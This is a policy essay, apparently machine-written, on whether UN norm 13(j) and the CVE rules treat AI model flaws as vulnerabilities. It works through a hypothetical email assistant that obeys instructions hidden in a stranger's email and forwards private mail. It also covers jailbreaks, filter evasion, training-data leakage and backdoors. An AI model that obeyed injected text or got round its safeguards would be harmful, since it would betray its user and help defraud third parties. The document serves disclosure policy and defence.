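# Whether flaws in AI models are vulnerabilities under the UN responsible disclosure norm

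## The UN norm, vulnerability disclosure and the flaws of AI models

In 2015, experts from 20 states agreed on 11 norms for how governments should use information and communications technologies (ICTs), the United Nations' term for digital systems and networks. Under one of these norms, states should encourage people who find vulnerabilities in ICTs to report them responsibly, and should share what they know about available fixes. It is usually called norm 13(j), after its place in paragraph 13 of the experts' report.

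In 2015 nobody was selling assistants built on large language models. These assistants now read email, write code and browse the web for their users, and they fail in some ways that ordinary software does not. Instructions in a stranger's email can redirect an assistant, and a user can word a request to get past its safety rules. It is an open question whether such failures are "ICT vulnerabilities" covered by norm 13(j). The answer affects who reports them, to whom, and what a government should do next.

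### The norms and their standing

A Group of Governmental Experts is a small UN committee. The General Assembly requests one, the Secretary-General sets it up with geographical balance in mind, and its members try to reach consensus on a report. The 2015 group included experts from China, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Kenya, and met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) lists all 11 norms in one paragraph. Several are restraints, such as not harming another state's computer emergency response teams. Others call for action, such as answering a request for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Norm 13(j) also calls for action.

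None of the norms is binding. The experts offered them as "recommendations for consideration by States" and wrote that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. According to the experts, norms can express what the international community expects and give states a standard for judging one another's conduct. The experts also accepted that some countries, particularly developing ones, might lack the capacity to carry out the recommendations immediately.

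In resolution 70/237, the General Assembly then called on member states to be guided by the 2015 report in their use of ICTs. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the resolution was adopted by consensus. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by a later group of experts from 25 states, added guidance on each norm.

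States now discuss the norms in a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. AI came up often at the plenary. According to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, speakers in the debate on threats described AI as a force multiplier that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities and makes phishing more convincing. This concern is about attackers using AI, which is a separate issue from flaws in AI systems.

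Norm 13(j) has political force but is not legally binding. A government that decides jailbreaks are not its responsibility can ignore the norm without breaking the law. Other governments can still cite the norm to criticize that government, but only if they share some understanding of what the norm covers.

### How an ordinary bug gets reported and fixed

The norm builds on a practice that security professionals call coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the flaw is not made public until there is a fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for years. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, sets out six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

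Suppose a photo viewer has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who opens a certain kind of malformed image. The researcher who notices the flaw is called the finder, and she is usually the reporter too. She looks up the vendor's disclosure policy, which should explain where to send a report and what testing is allowed, and commit the vendor to taking no legal action over good-faith research. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises vendors to set themselves a deadline for replying, such as two to three business days.

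The vendor's engineers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a patch. Ideally they also search the rest of their code for the same mistake and let the researcher check the patch before release. Meanwhile, both sides keep the problem secret, an arrangement called an embargo. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since an attacker may find the bug independently, and that leaks are more likely when an embargo has many participants.

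If a vendor never answers, or the faulty code is in many companies' products, a third party such as CERT/CC or a government agency can act as coordinator. It contacts the vendors and tries to keep them on a common timetable. Coordinators have some leverage. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may publish a vulnerability as early as 45 days after it first tries to reach an unresponsive vendor, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC also has a 45-day deadline. It concedes that large organisations can find this tough to meet, and argues that a shorter deadline would not realistically help.

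When the patch is ready, the vendor or coordinator publishes an entry in a public catalogue, called a CVE record, and an advisory listing which versions have the bug, how much damage it could do and what customers should install. The deployers, who range from a hospital's IT department to a person with a laptop, then apply the patch. Vendors sometimes include the fix in a routine update without announcing it. The agencies advise against such "silent fixes" because far fewer customers are likely to install them. With a cloud service, the vendor and the deployer may be the same company, and the customer has nothing to install. Many AI assistants run this way.

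### Numbers, types and scores

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Each record has a unique number, so two people who cite the same number can be sure they mean the same vulnerability.

The numbers are assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may each assign them within a stated scope, often their own products. In 2026 ENISA counted 510 CNAs, nearly all of them spread across 42 countries. If a product's supplier has no CNA, a "CNA of last resort" can assign the number. MITRE, an American non-profit, is the CNA of last resort for part of the system, and it can also assign a number after a valid dispute over another CNA's decision. Still, the company that made a product is often the first to decide whether a report about it deserves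 a number.

Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a catalogue of types of mistake. The photo viewer's bug would get its own CVE number, and its record would point to the CWE entry for the general error, perhaps writing data past the end of reserved memory. Many unrelated bugs share that entry.

A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of flaws. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as how an attacker would reach it and what the attacker could damage, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In recent versions, a score from 4.0 is medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a database that uses these scores.

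The questions about damage concern three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. An intruder who copies a mailbox breaches confidentiality, one who rewrites the messages breaches integrity, and one who knocks the mail server offline breaches availability. NIST, citing the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, holds that a flaw with no effect on any of the three should have no CVE record. This rule makes it harder to count at least one of the flaws below as a vulnerability.

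### Four flaws in one email assistant

A company might sell an email assistant that reads the user's inbox, summarises it, drafts replies and sends them. The assistant has two parts, a model and an application. The model, which the company licenses from an AI developer, is a trained network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The application is the software that loads the model, feeds it text and acts on its output. The input text includes the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails.

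The first flaw is in the code that loads the model's weights from a file. The code handles the file unsafely, so an attacker who tampers with the file can run commands on the company's servers, which harms the company and its customers. The same mistake could occur in a program that opens photographs, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The maintainers of the loading code can write a patch, and whoever runs the code can install it.

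Now suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing text that tells the assistant to forward some private messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model treats the stranger's text as an instruction, and the application sends the messages. The user is the victim, despite having only received an email and asked for a summary. This is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model processes, as it does here, so the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant.

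This second flaw is harder to locate. Part of it lies in the model, which takes in instructions and data as a single stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart. Part lies in the application, whose designers gave a model with that weakness access to a full inbox and the ability to send mail. The developer can train the model to resist instructions contained in data more often, and the company can make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. These steps are mitigations, which lower the chance of an attack or the harm it does. A remedy would remove the flaw, as a patch does for the photo viewer.

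In the third case, the attacker is the user. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, including requests to write fraudulent messages, and the user finds a wording that gets the model to write one anyway. This is a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. People often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the techniques do overlap, but the difference that matters for disclosure is who is harmed. Nobody has read or altered the user's mail, and the assistant is running normally. The harm falls on the people who receive the fraudulent message, who may never have heard of the assistant. The flaw lies in how the model was trained to refuse and in any filters the company has placed around it, so the developer can retrain the model and the company can add filters. However, the user of the photo viewer would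 be keen to install a fix, whereas here the fix would work against the user.

The last flaw is that the model reproduces passages of its training text word for word when asked suitable questions. The developer trained it on a huge body of text, some of which contains names, addresses and private correspondence. The flaw can expose this information without an intruder in the mailbox or a forbidden request, and it harms the people in those passages, who may not be customers of anyone involved. Because the flaw is in the weights, it is a model-level weakness, meaning that any other product built on the model would have it too. The same category includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can later trigger. The email company can screen the assistant's output for personal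 data, but to remove the data from the model, the developer would have to change the weights, perhaps by retraining it without the text in question. If the developer has published the weights, that would not change the copies other people already have.

### Vulnerability, norm and duty

Deciding how norm 13(j) applies to each of these four flaws involves three questions: whether the flaw is a vulnerability, whether the norm covers it, and what a state should do about it under the norm. Arguments about AI and disclosure often confuse these questions.

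Whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends heavily on the definition used. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak fits if the developer's list of forbidden outputs is a security policy, but not if it is closer to an editorial policy. CISA and its partners refer to an exploitable weakness in "software, hardware, or configuration", which leaves open whether a file of weights is software. The US statute that CISA cites as its authority is broader, covering any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a "security control". A lawyer could argue either way about whether a model's training to refuse is such a control. The loading bug easily meets all these definitions. The email injection and the leaked training data clearly affect confidentiality, which helps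 them qualify under the CVE Program's approach. The jailbreak is harder to classify because it leaves the assistant's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability under the catalogue's rules does not settle whether the norm applies. The UN experts wrote about ICT vulnerabilities and said the norm aimed to limit threats to ICTs and to infrastructure that depends on them. An injected email that empties a mailbox is plainly such a threat. A jailbroken model that helps someone write a fraudulent letter is a threat to the person who receives it, but may not harm the computers involved. Governments could also agree to apply the norm to an AI flaw that no CNA would give a number, because the catalogue's rules do not bind them.

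The norm concerns the conditions for reporting vulnerabilities and sharing information about remedies, and does not require governments to repair anything. Sven Herpig of the think tank Interface turned it into 16 measures for states in Interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024). The five baseline measures begin with naming a national contact point and coordinator, and include a disclosure policy for the government's own systems and legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities. More advanced measures include better sharing of mitigations, and the most advanced include curbs on the trade in vulnerabilities.

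Some of this would carry over to AI with little change. A law that shields good-faith researchers can cover someone who tests a chatbot for jailbreaks as readily as someone who tests a photo viewer, and the law is useful even if nobody can fix the flaws they find. CISA already lists AI among the technologies its coordination programme covers, alongside medical devices and industrial control systems, but the list does not distinguish a bug in the loading code from a jailbreak.

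Sharing remedies is harder for AI flaws because some may have none. This is a weaker objection to including them than it first appears, because disclosure has never strictly depended on a patch. CERT/CC's description of the remediation phase allows for other mechanisms, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists "fixes or mitigation advice" among the usual products of the process. The 45-day rule exists for cases in which no fix has appeared. The embargo is harder to apply to AI flaws, because its purpose is to protect users until a patch comes out. If the flaw is a standing tendency of the model and the developer can only make attacks rarer, there is no patch date to wait for, and the finder, the developer and any government coordinating between them have to choose another time to tell the public.

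## What the UN texts say about ICT vulnerabilities

Norm 13(j), which UN experts wrote in 2015, is a single sentence. Neither it nor the five paragraphs of guidance that experts added in 2021 define "ICT vulnerabilities". Anyone deciding whether a jailbreak counts therefore has to rely on the wording of those two texts and on what governments have said since. The wording plainly covers the bug in the email assistant's loading code and very probably covers the injected email. But a government that wanted to exclude jailbreaks could make a respectable argument from the same wording.

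### The sentence of 2015

Under the first half of the norm, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities". Other people do the reporting, and governments make it easy and safe for them. A researcher who finds the bug in the photo viewer, for example, would report it to the vendor. Interface also understands the norm as governments fostering the conditions for coordinated disclosure. Digital Watch's online explainer, *UN Cyber Norm J*, lists vendors, security firms, ethical hackers and civil society organisations among those who help put the norm into practice.

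The wording of the norm's first half does not direct governments to disclose every flaw they know about. Many people would call it irresponsible for an intelligence service to find a flaw in a phone's operating system and keep it secret in order to break into phones. In the UN working group that reported in 2021, some states raised concerns about the stockpiling of vulnerabilities and the lack of clear processes for disclosing them. But a government that stockpiles flaws can still encourage researchers to report theirs, so it has not gone against that wording. Similarly, if a government's own testers find a way to jailbreak a commercial AI model, the wording does not direct them to inform the developer.

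Under the second half, which concerns their own conduct, states should "share associated information on available remedies to such vulnerabilities". The information is about remedies, so a government that passes on a vendor's patch notes has done what the experts recommended, even if it withholds the technical details of the flaw. The experts did not say who should receive the information, though other states and the public are the obvious candidates.

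The word "available" matters a good deal for AI, because this half of the norm does not apply until somebody has a remedy to share. The experts did not explain whether a mitigation, such as making the assistant ask the user before it sends mail, would count as a remedy.

The rest of the sentence gives the purpose: "to limit and possibly eliminate potential threats to ICTs and ICT-dependent infrastructure". "Limit and possibly eliminate" suggests the experts would have accepted partial measures, which is a reason to count mitigations as remedies. The reference to "ICTs and ICT-dependent infrastructure" weakens the case for covering jailbreaks, because when a jailbroken model writes a fraudulent letter, the victim is neither a system nor infrastructure.

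The history of the text does little to fill the gap in the definition. Andraz Kastelic of UNIDIR traces it in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), a survey of the UN talks. The 2010 expert group found that states had no shared understanding of norms in this field. The 2013 group discussed norms derived from existing international law. The 2015 group gave international law its own agenda item and wrote 11 voluntary norms separately, so a lawyer probably cannot trace norm 13(j) back to a treaty and borrow a definition from it.

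Some governments also dispute how much the 2015 experts' intentions should matter. Kastelic reports that Cuba and Iran were among the governments that argued the group was not inclusive enough for its norms to reflect universal agreement, although the General Assembly welcomed its report without a vote. Those governments give more weight to texts that all member states negotiated.

The United Nations published a commentary on the norms, which a group of scholars and other experts wrote after an open call for comments (Tikk, Homburger and colleagues, 2017, in *Civil Society and Disarmament 2017*). The 24-page chapter on this norm is Tsagourias (2018), in *Recommendation 13 (j)*. The commentary suggests how to interpret the 2015 recommendations, and a government may find it persuasive. But the states did not negotiate it, so it is not evidence of what they agreed. It also appeared years before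 companies began selling assistants built on large language models.

### The guidance of 2021

The United Nations report of 2021 deals with norm 13(j) in paragraphs 60 to 64. Most of this guidance uses the softer "could consider" or "can" rather than the norm's "should", so a state that ignores a particular suggestion has not necessarily fallen short of the norm.

The experts first want states to ensure that vulnerabilities "are addressed quickly", before malicious actors can exploit them. "Addressed" is broader than "fixed". A company that stops its assistant from sending mail without permission has addressed the injected email attack, even if the model is still as likely to follow the injected instructions.

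They then recommend coordinated disclosure, which can "minimize the harm to society posed by vulnerable products". It can also give countries and their emergency response teams a regular way to report flaws and ask one another for help, which is useful even when there is no patch. For example, if assistants in 50 countries use one developer's model, the national response teams will want to know about a new kind of prompt injection by email, whether or not the developer can stop it.

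Paragraph 62 comes closest to addressing stockpiling. The experts suggest that states could set up impartial legal frameworks and policies "to guide decision-making on the handling of ICT vulnerabilities". Such a framework could cover a government's decision to keep a flaw secret or disclose it, but the experts do not say which it should choose. They also suggest curbing the commercial distribution of vulnerabilities, because misuse could endanger international peace or human rights, and legally protecting researchers and penetration testers, who attack systems to test them.

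If jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, a government that followed the suggestion about commercial distribution would have to consider restricting their sale, even though a jailbreak can be a paragraph of ordinary text. It would then need to distinguish people who sell jailbreaks from consultants who write them for a developer's own safety tests. Supporters of a wide definition usually want to improve reporting, but the same definition would also apply to any restrictions on sales.

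Under paragraph 63, states can work with industry on guidance and incentives for reporting, "consistent with relevant international technical standards". The guidance could cover who does what, which technical details to publish and how to handle sensitive data. Handling sensitive data is a practical problem for the training-data flaw. To prove that a model reproduces private correspondence, the researcher has to extract some, so her report contains a stranger's letters. A government could help by telling her how to store the letters and whom to send them to, without first deciding whether the leak is a vulnerability.

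In paragraph 64, the experts suggest that states use regional bodies and other existing channels to develop "a shared understanding of the mechanisms and processes" for disclosure. They evidently expected states to differ over how disclosure should work. They make no similar suggestion about what "vulnerability" means.

### Clues to an undefined term

The experts used the word "vulnerability" loosely. In the opening of paragraph 13 of the 2015 United Nations report, they referred generally to "existing and emerging threats, risks and vulnerabilities". In 2021, they wrote that differences between countries in skills, resources and laws increase "vulnerabilities and risk for all States". A vulnerability here is a country's condition, perhaps its lack of a trained response team, which nobody could report to a vendor.

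Another passage in the 2021 report is closer to AI. The experts warned that new and emerging technologies have "ever-evolving properties and characteristics" that expand the attack surface, "creating new vectors and vulnerabilities" for attackers to exploit. Their examples were the Internet of Things and operational technology (the computers that run machinery). They did not mention AI there, but they clearly expected new technologies to bring new kinds of vulnerability, and a definition limited to the kinds known in 2015 would fit badly with that expectation.

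The experts probably did not choose the word "products" in paragraph 61's phrase "vulnerable products" to exclude anything, since they wrote about "ICT products and services" elsewhere in the same report. Read alone, the word could suggest that flaws in AI models are not covered, because a product is something a vendor ships, such as a photo viewer, and a trained model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is not an obvious defect in a product. The full phrase also refers to harm "to society", which is wider than the norm's own concern with threats to ICTs.

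The best evidence for a strict definition comes from the guidance on a different norm, 13(i), which concerns supply chains and malicious tools. Under paragraph 58(c), states can consider banning harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of product flaws that "may compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems and networks. If the experts understood vulnerabilities partly in terms of these three properties, the jailbroken assistant doesn't have one.

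The paragraph concerns what states should forbid, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a definition of a vulnerability. The words about confidentiality, integrity and availability may only identify which vulnerabilities people should be prohibited from exploiting. If every vulnerability threatened those properties, the experts would hardly have needed to add them. A government could sensibly forbid the exploitation of a narrow set of flaws while encouraging people to report a much wider set.

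In the same passage, the experts counted backdoors among harmful hidden functions. The email assistant doesn't have a backdoor, but a model does if someone plants a secret trigger in its weights. That trigger is a hidden function in the ordinary sense of the words, so a state can act on it under norm 13(i) whatever its view of norm 13(j).

The reference to technical standards leads to a definition in ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure. Its 2018 edition defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a system, product, component or service that violates an implicit or explicit security policy. CERT/CC uses a very similar definition.

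The definition suits AI in several ways. It covers services, so a cloud-based assistant qualifies. It also covers behaviour, so nobody has to find a faulty line of code, and it does not require a remedy to exist. Policies can be implicit, which matters because users of an email assistant assume that strangers cannot give it orders. The CVE Program's definition is stricter because it requires an effect on at least one of the three security properties.

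Under the ISO/IEC definition, as under CERT/CC's, whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on whether the developer's list of forbidden outputs is a *security* policy.

The UN experts did not adopt the ISO/IEC definition. Their guidance on norm 13(j) does not name the standard, and paragraph 63 points to technical standards as a model for reporting and managing vulnerabilities, not for defining them. But a government that follows their advice will probably consult ISO/IEC 29147 when it writes its own guidance, and is likely to adopt the definition along with the procedures. The standard is therefore better evidence of how the norm will work in practice than of what the experts meant.

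### A broad reading and a narrow one

On the broad reading, an AI system is an ICT, so an exploitable flaw in it is an ICT vulnerability. It is hard to dispute that an AI system is an ICT, since the email assistant is software running a trained network on ordinary servers. Brazil told the other UN members in July 2026 that the norms had lasted because their drafters focused "on actions rather than on specific technologies". The 2021 passage on new technologies also supports this reading.

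The word "exploit" is broad enough to cover a student persuading a tutoring chatbot to write his essay, or a customer talking a shop's chatbot into a discount. The General Assembly is unlikely to have had either case in mind. The broad reading therefore needs a limit, which the purpose clause provides by tying the norm to threats to ICTs and to infrastructure that depends on them.

On the narrow reading, an ICT vulnerability is a defect in a product that breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability and has a remedy. Each part has some basis in the texts: "vulnerable products" in paragraph 61, the three properties in paragraph 58(c), and "available remedies" in the norm. This definition also fits the kind of bug that the disclosure system handles every day, which is probably what most of the experts had in mind.

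The requirement of a remedy is the weakest part of the narrow reading. When the researcher reports the photo viewer's bug, no patch exists. If a flaw had to have a remedy before it counted as a vulnerability, the bug would become one only after the vendor had fixed it, and there would be nothing to report until then. The word "available" would also be redundant, because every vulnerability would have a remedy by definition. The narrow reading could instead require only that somebody could fix the flaw in principle. That is more sensible, but whether flaws in AI models qualify would then depend on experiments with defences and retraining, which a close reading of a UN report cannot replace.

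The case for requiring a breach is much stronger. The requirement matches professional practice and fits the purpose clause, since an attacker who breaches one of the three properties has harmed an ICT. The table applies the plain form of both readings to the email assistant.

| Flaw | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code for loading the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Injected email that forwards private messages | Covered | Covered if protection in the application counts as a remedy |
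| Jailbreak that produces a fraudulent letter | Covered, unless the purpose clause excludes it | Not covered |
| Training text that the model reproduces | Covered | Doubtful, because of both the breach and the remedy |

The injected email fits the narrow reading better than its reputation as an unfixable problem would suggest, because the company can repair its own application. An application that sends private mail to an unknown address without asking anyone has a defect that breaches confidentiality, and a programmer can quickly add a confirmation step. Even a strict reader would want that defect reported. The model's underlying weakness is a harder case, and a government that took the narrow view might encourage reports about every application built on the model while having no position on the model itself.

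Whether leaked training text fits paragraph 58(c) could depend on where the text came from, even for two leaks from the same model. The paragraph is about the confidentiality of "systems and networks", and nobody has broken into either. If the developer copied the passage from a public web page, it is not obvious that the model has disclosed a secret. If the passage came from private correspondence, the breach of confidentiality is clear, but it is unclear whether anyone can remove the passage from the weights.

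Whether a jailbreak falls within the norm's purpose depends largely on what the user gets from it. Unlike a fraudulent letter, working malware for a hospital's network threatens ICTs and the infrastructure that relies on them, which is the norm's concern. But the same jailbreak may produce both. A government that relied on the purpose clause would have to sort jailbreaks by what they let users produce, and the person reporting one often won't know the full range.

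That is an awkward way to run a reporting system, but it is possible. A government could encourage people to report all jailbreaks to the developer and get involved only when a jailbreak helps attackers break into systems. This would combine the broad reading's view of what a vulnerability can be with a limit from the norm itself. It seems to fit the text better than either reading alone, but it is an interpretation, and no UN body has endorsed it.

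### What governments have said since 2021

From 2021 to 2025 the discussion took place in an Open-ended Working Group, in which every UN member could take part. The group adopted its last report, the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (United Nations, 2025), in July 2025. This was after the rise of large language models, so the members could have addressed flaws in those models.

In paragraph 26, in the chapter on threats, the states noted that emerging technologies such as AI could bring "both vulnerabilities as well as security solutions", with possible effects on international security. "Vulnerabilities" here could mean weaknesses in AI systems or bugs that AI helps attackers find in other software. The meaning is clearer a little later, where the states underscored the need to "ensure the safety and security" of AI systems and of the data used to train models.

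The UN's members have agreed that the security of AI systems, as distinct from the misuse of AI by attackers, is a proper concern for talks on ICT security. This supports the broad reading, because a government can no longer argue that a weakness in a model falls outside those talks. But the sentence contains nothing about reporting, researchers or remedies, and its phrase "safety and security" is broad enough to cover almost any worry about AI. The same paragraph also describes AI models as tools for attackers that have lowered the barriers to malicious activity through AI-generated malware and deepfakes.

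Other parts of the United Nations report are less relevant. In paragraph 20 the states listed technologies that are increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity, including cloud services, data centres, firewalls and routers, but not AI systems. In paragraph 23 they expressed concern about the exploitation of "ICT product vulnerabilities" and gave security by design as a main answer. In the chapter on norms they elaborated on five of the 11, including those on due diligence and supply chains, but not on norm 13(j).

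That omission reflects the group's debate. Kastelic counted more than 800 interventions on norms over the group's 11 sessions and sorted them into seven prominent themes, none of which was vulnerability reporting. The dominant theme was whether to write new norms or carry out the existing ones, which took up much of the later sessions.

States disagreed about vulnerabilities, mostly over who has what obligations to whom. In 2021, China proposed that suppliers commit to telling partners and users promptly about serious vulnerabilities and to offering remedies. El Salvador wanted better protection for people who penetrate systems in good faith to address vulnerabilities. Iran proposed that states refrain from abusing supply chains under their control to create vulnerabilities in products, which placed the blame on governments rather than careless programmers. Kastelic lists all three among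 the proposals that failed to win consensus.

States also disagreed about the trade in vulnerabilities. The 2021 experts had put it under norm 13(j), but in the working group Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland pressed for limits on commercial hacking tools under norm 13(i). In the final compromise text, states expressed concern about the growing market in intrusion tools and in hardware and software vulnerabilities, but emphasised that governments could use such capabilities lawfully and that countermeasures should not keep developing countries from obtaining ICT tools for lawful purposes. This is weaker than the 2021 suggestion to curb commercial distribution.

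None of these disputes was about the definition. Early on, Cuba and Iran suggested negotiating common definitions of cybersecurity terms, and El Salvador suggested that countries share their national ones. The final report encourages states to share their views on technical terms voluntarily. A government that wanted "ICT vulnerability" to include prompt injection could therefore state that view without reopening the norm.

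Several governments raised AI but did not address whether flaws in AI models are vulnerabilities under the norm. South Africa (2024) told the working group that it could support a new norm against "AI powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". Attacks on AI systems usually exploit flaws in them, so the proposal overlaps with this subject. South Africa presented it as a complement to the existing norms, in the context of filling gaps, so it may have thought that they did not fully protect AI systems. It could still have believed that norm 13(j) already covered flaws in AI models, because that norm helps defenders, while the proposed one would restrain attackers. At another session, according to EU Cyber Direct's *United Nations OEWG on ICT security*, South Africa warned about the manipulation of AI to disrupt vital systems.

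Bangladesh's contribution shows how AI and vulnerability disclosure have been treated as separate subjects. In a statement to the working group, the Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN warned that attackers could use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It also asked the group to consider ways of "promoting responsible vulnerability disclosure practices", but in connection with software supply chains. Bangladesh later proposed a norm under which AI built into ICT systems should be transparent, accountable and unbiased. A model's bias is not something that an intruder exploits. This proposal also failed to win consensus.

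The pattern continued at the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary in July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript, includes the debate on threats. The Netherlands warned that language models could help attackers discover unknown vulnerabilities. Iran complained of cyber and physical attacks on infrastructure, including its AI facilities. New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to avoid duplicating other UN work on AI and to concentrate on what AI means for cybersecurity. That focus would cover flaws in models, but New Zealand did not mention them.

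In the debate on norms, Costa Rica wanted states to turn responsible behaviour into practical measures, including vulnerability disclosure. Italy went further and asked states to promote coordinated disclosure and "clear legal safeguards for good-faith security researchers". Italy's request is nearly identical to norm 13(j). Neither speech mentions AI flaws in the United Nations transcript.

The digital rights organisation Access Now made a more direct request in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, calling for "specific recognition" that AI tools have glaring security vulnerabilities. It described the consequences for confidential data, the integrity of information and the availability of systems, so its request would cover the injected email even under a fairly strict definition of a vulnerability. As a non-governmental organisation, Access Now can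 present arguments to the states but has no part in their consensus.

The final report, Kastelic's survey, and the speeches by Costa Rica and Italy contain no case of a state invoking norm 13(j) for a flaw in an AI model. A delegation may have done so in a speech that attracted little notice, since Kastelic describes his list of proposals as non-exhaustive. Still, applying the norm to AI models has not become a position that other governments feel obliged to answer.

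This silence does not mean that states reject applying the norm to AI. Some diplomats may think it obvious that the norm covers AI, and others may never have considered the question. Either way, a government that criticised another for ignoring reports of prompt injection could for now cite the text of the norm and the 2025 sentence on securing AI systems, but not a shared understanding that the norm applies to those systems.

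Colombia proposed building such an understanding by having states publish their national positions on specific norms. It told the July plenary that there were still questions about how states would interpret and apply the norms. The Mechanism's thematic groups, which are due to meet in December 2026, could take this up. South Africa and Malawi have asked for attention to the norms on critical infrastructure there, so the groups may not get to norm 13(j) until later.

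## Whether the CVE rules admit flaws in models

The UN experts did not define "ICT vulnerabilities", but the people who run the CVE catalogue need a definition. When a researcher requests a CVE number, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must decide whether her report describes a vulnerability. The current rules for that decision took effect in August 2026. Two of the email assistant's four flaws, the loading bug and the injected email, clearly qualify under them. The leaked training text has a good chance of qualifying, but the jailbreak is unlikely to.

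### What a flaw needs to get a number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second, which is very close to CERT/CC's definition, covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

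NIST relies on the first half of the CVE definition when it holds that a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability should have no CVE record. But it is unclear whether the second half restates the first or offers another way to qualify. Elsewhere in the rules, the examples of a security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for a target, "or another violation of security policy". Under that wording, violating a security policy is itself a security impact. A CNA could therefore reasonably read the definition more broadly than NIST does.

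A CNA should assign a CVE number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its scope. The record must name at least one affected product, with details such as its supplier and version. A model that a developer sells under a name and version number seems to meet this requirement. CNAs may not grant or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology involved, and the rules list artificial intelligence as an example.

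A flaw can have a CVE number even if nobody knows how to fix it, so fixability matters less than arguments about AI tend to imply. Under the rules, CNAs should assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available". They ask whether flaws can be fixed independently in order to decide how many numbers to assign. If the photo viewer's engineers can repair one bug without touching another, the two bugs get separate numbers. If the CNA can't tell, the bugs share one.

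A supplier that is a CNA usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must make its own determination. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process. Suppliers do not always win these disputes. In one case in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a vendor and the CNA acting for a researcher disagreed over whether a vulnerability existed, and the dispute ended with a published record. A supplier that calls its own flaw a vulnerability will rarely meet resistance, because other CNAs should accept its judgment. An AI developer could use this rule to get flaws accepted when outsiders would struggle to do so.

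### The email assistant under the rules

The bug in the loading code clearly qualifies for a CVE number because it is in software with a name and a version. If several companies' products contain the same code, they share one number.

The injected email also qualifies, since it lets a stranger obtain private messages through a weakness in a product. It is harder to settle how many CVE numbers to assign, because every assistant built on the same model may have the same weakness. One rule covers products that inherit a vulnerability from another product they use. If there is a secure way to use that other product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If there is no secure way, all the applications share one number. CNAs that are unsure should assign separate numbers.

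So a CNA would have to decide whether anyone can securely let a language model read strangers' email. An assistant that asks before it sends anything is much safer, which is a reason to assign a separate CVE number to each assistant that doesn't ask. Even then, the injected text could still distort the summary that the user reads. A CNA that thought no design was secure would have to assign a single number for the shared weakness, which would in effect be a number for the model. Oddly, the rule therefore strengthens the case for giving a model its own record when the model is harder to use safely.

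Suppose the company adds a filter that looks for injected instructions, and the researcher rewords her email to get past it. CNAs should not normally count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. But they may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, or keep it under the original CVE ID. The outcome could depend largely on whether the company had described its filter as a fix.

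The same rule is a serious obstacle to counting the jailbreak as a vulnerability. Even a CNA that accepts a policy violation as a security impact must still consider what the user bypassed. A filter that scans requests for signs of fraud is clearly an imperfect detection technique. The model's training to refuse fits that description less well, because the model declines to write something rather than detecting an attack on a computer, but many CNAs would probably treat it the same way.

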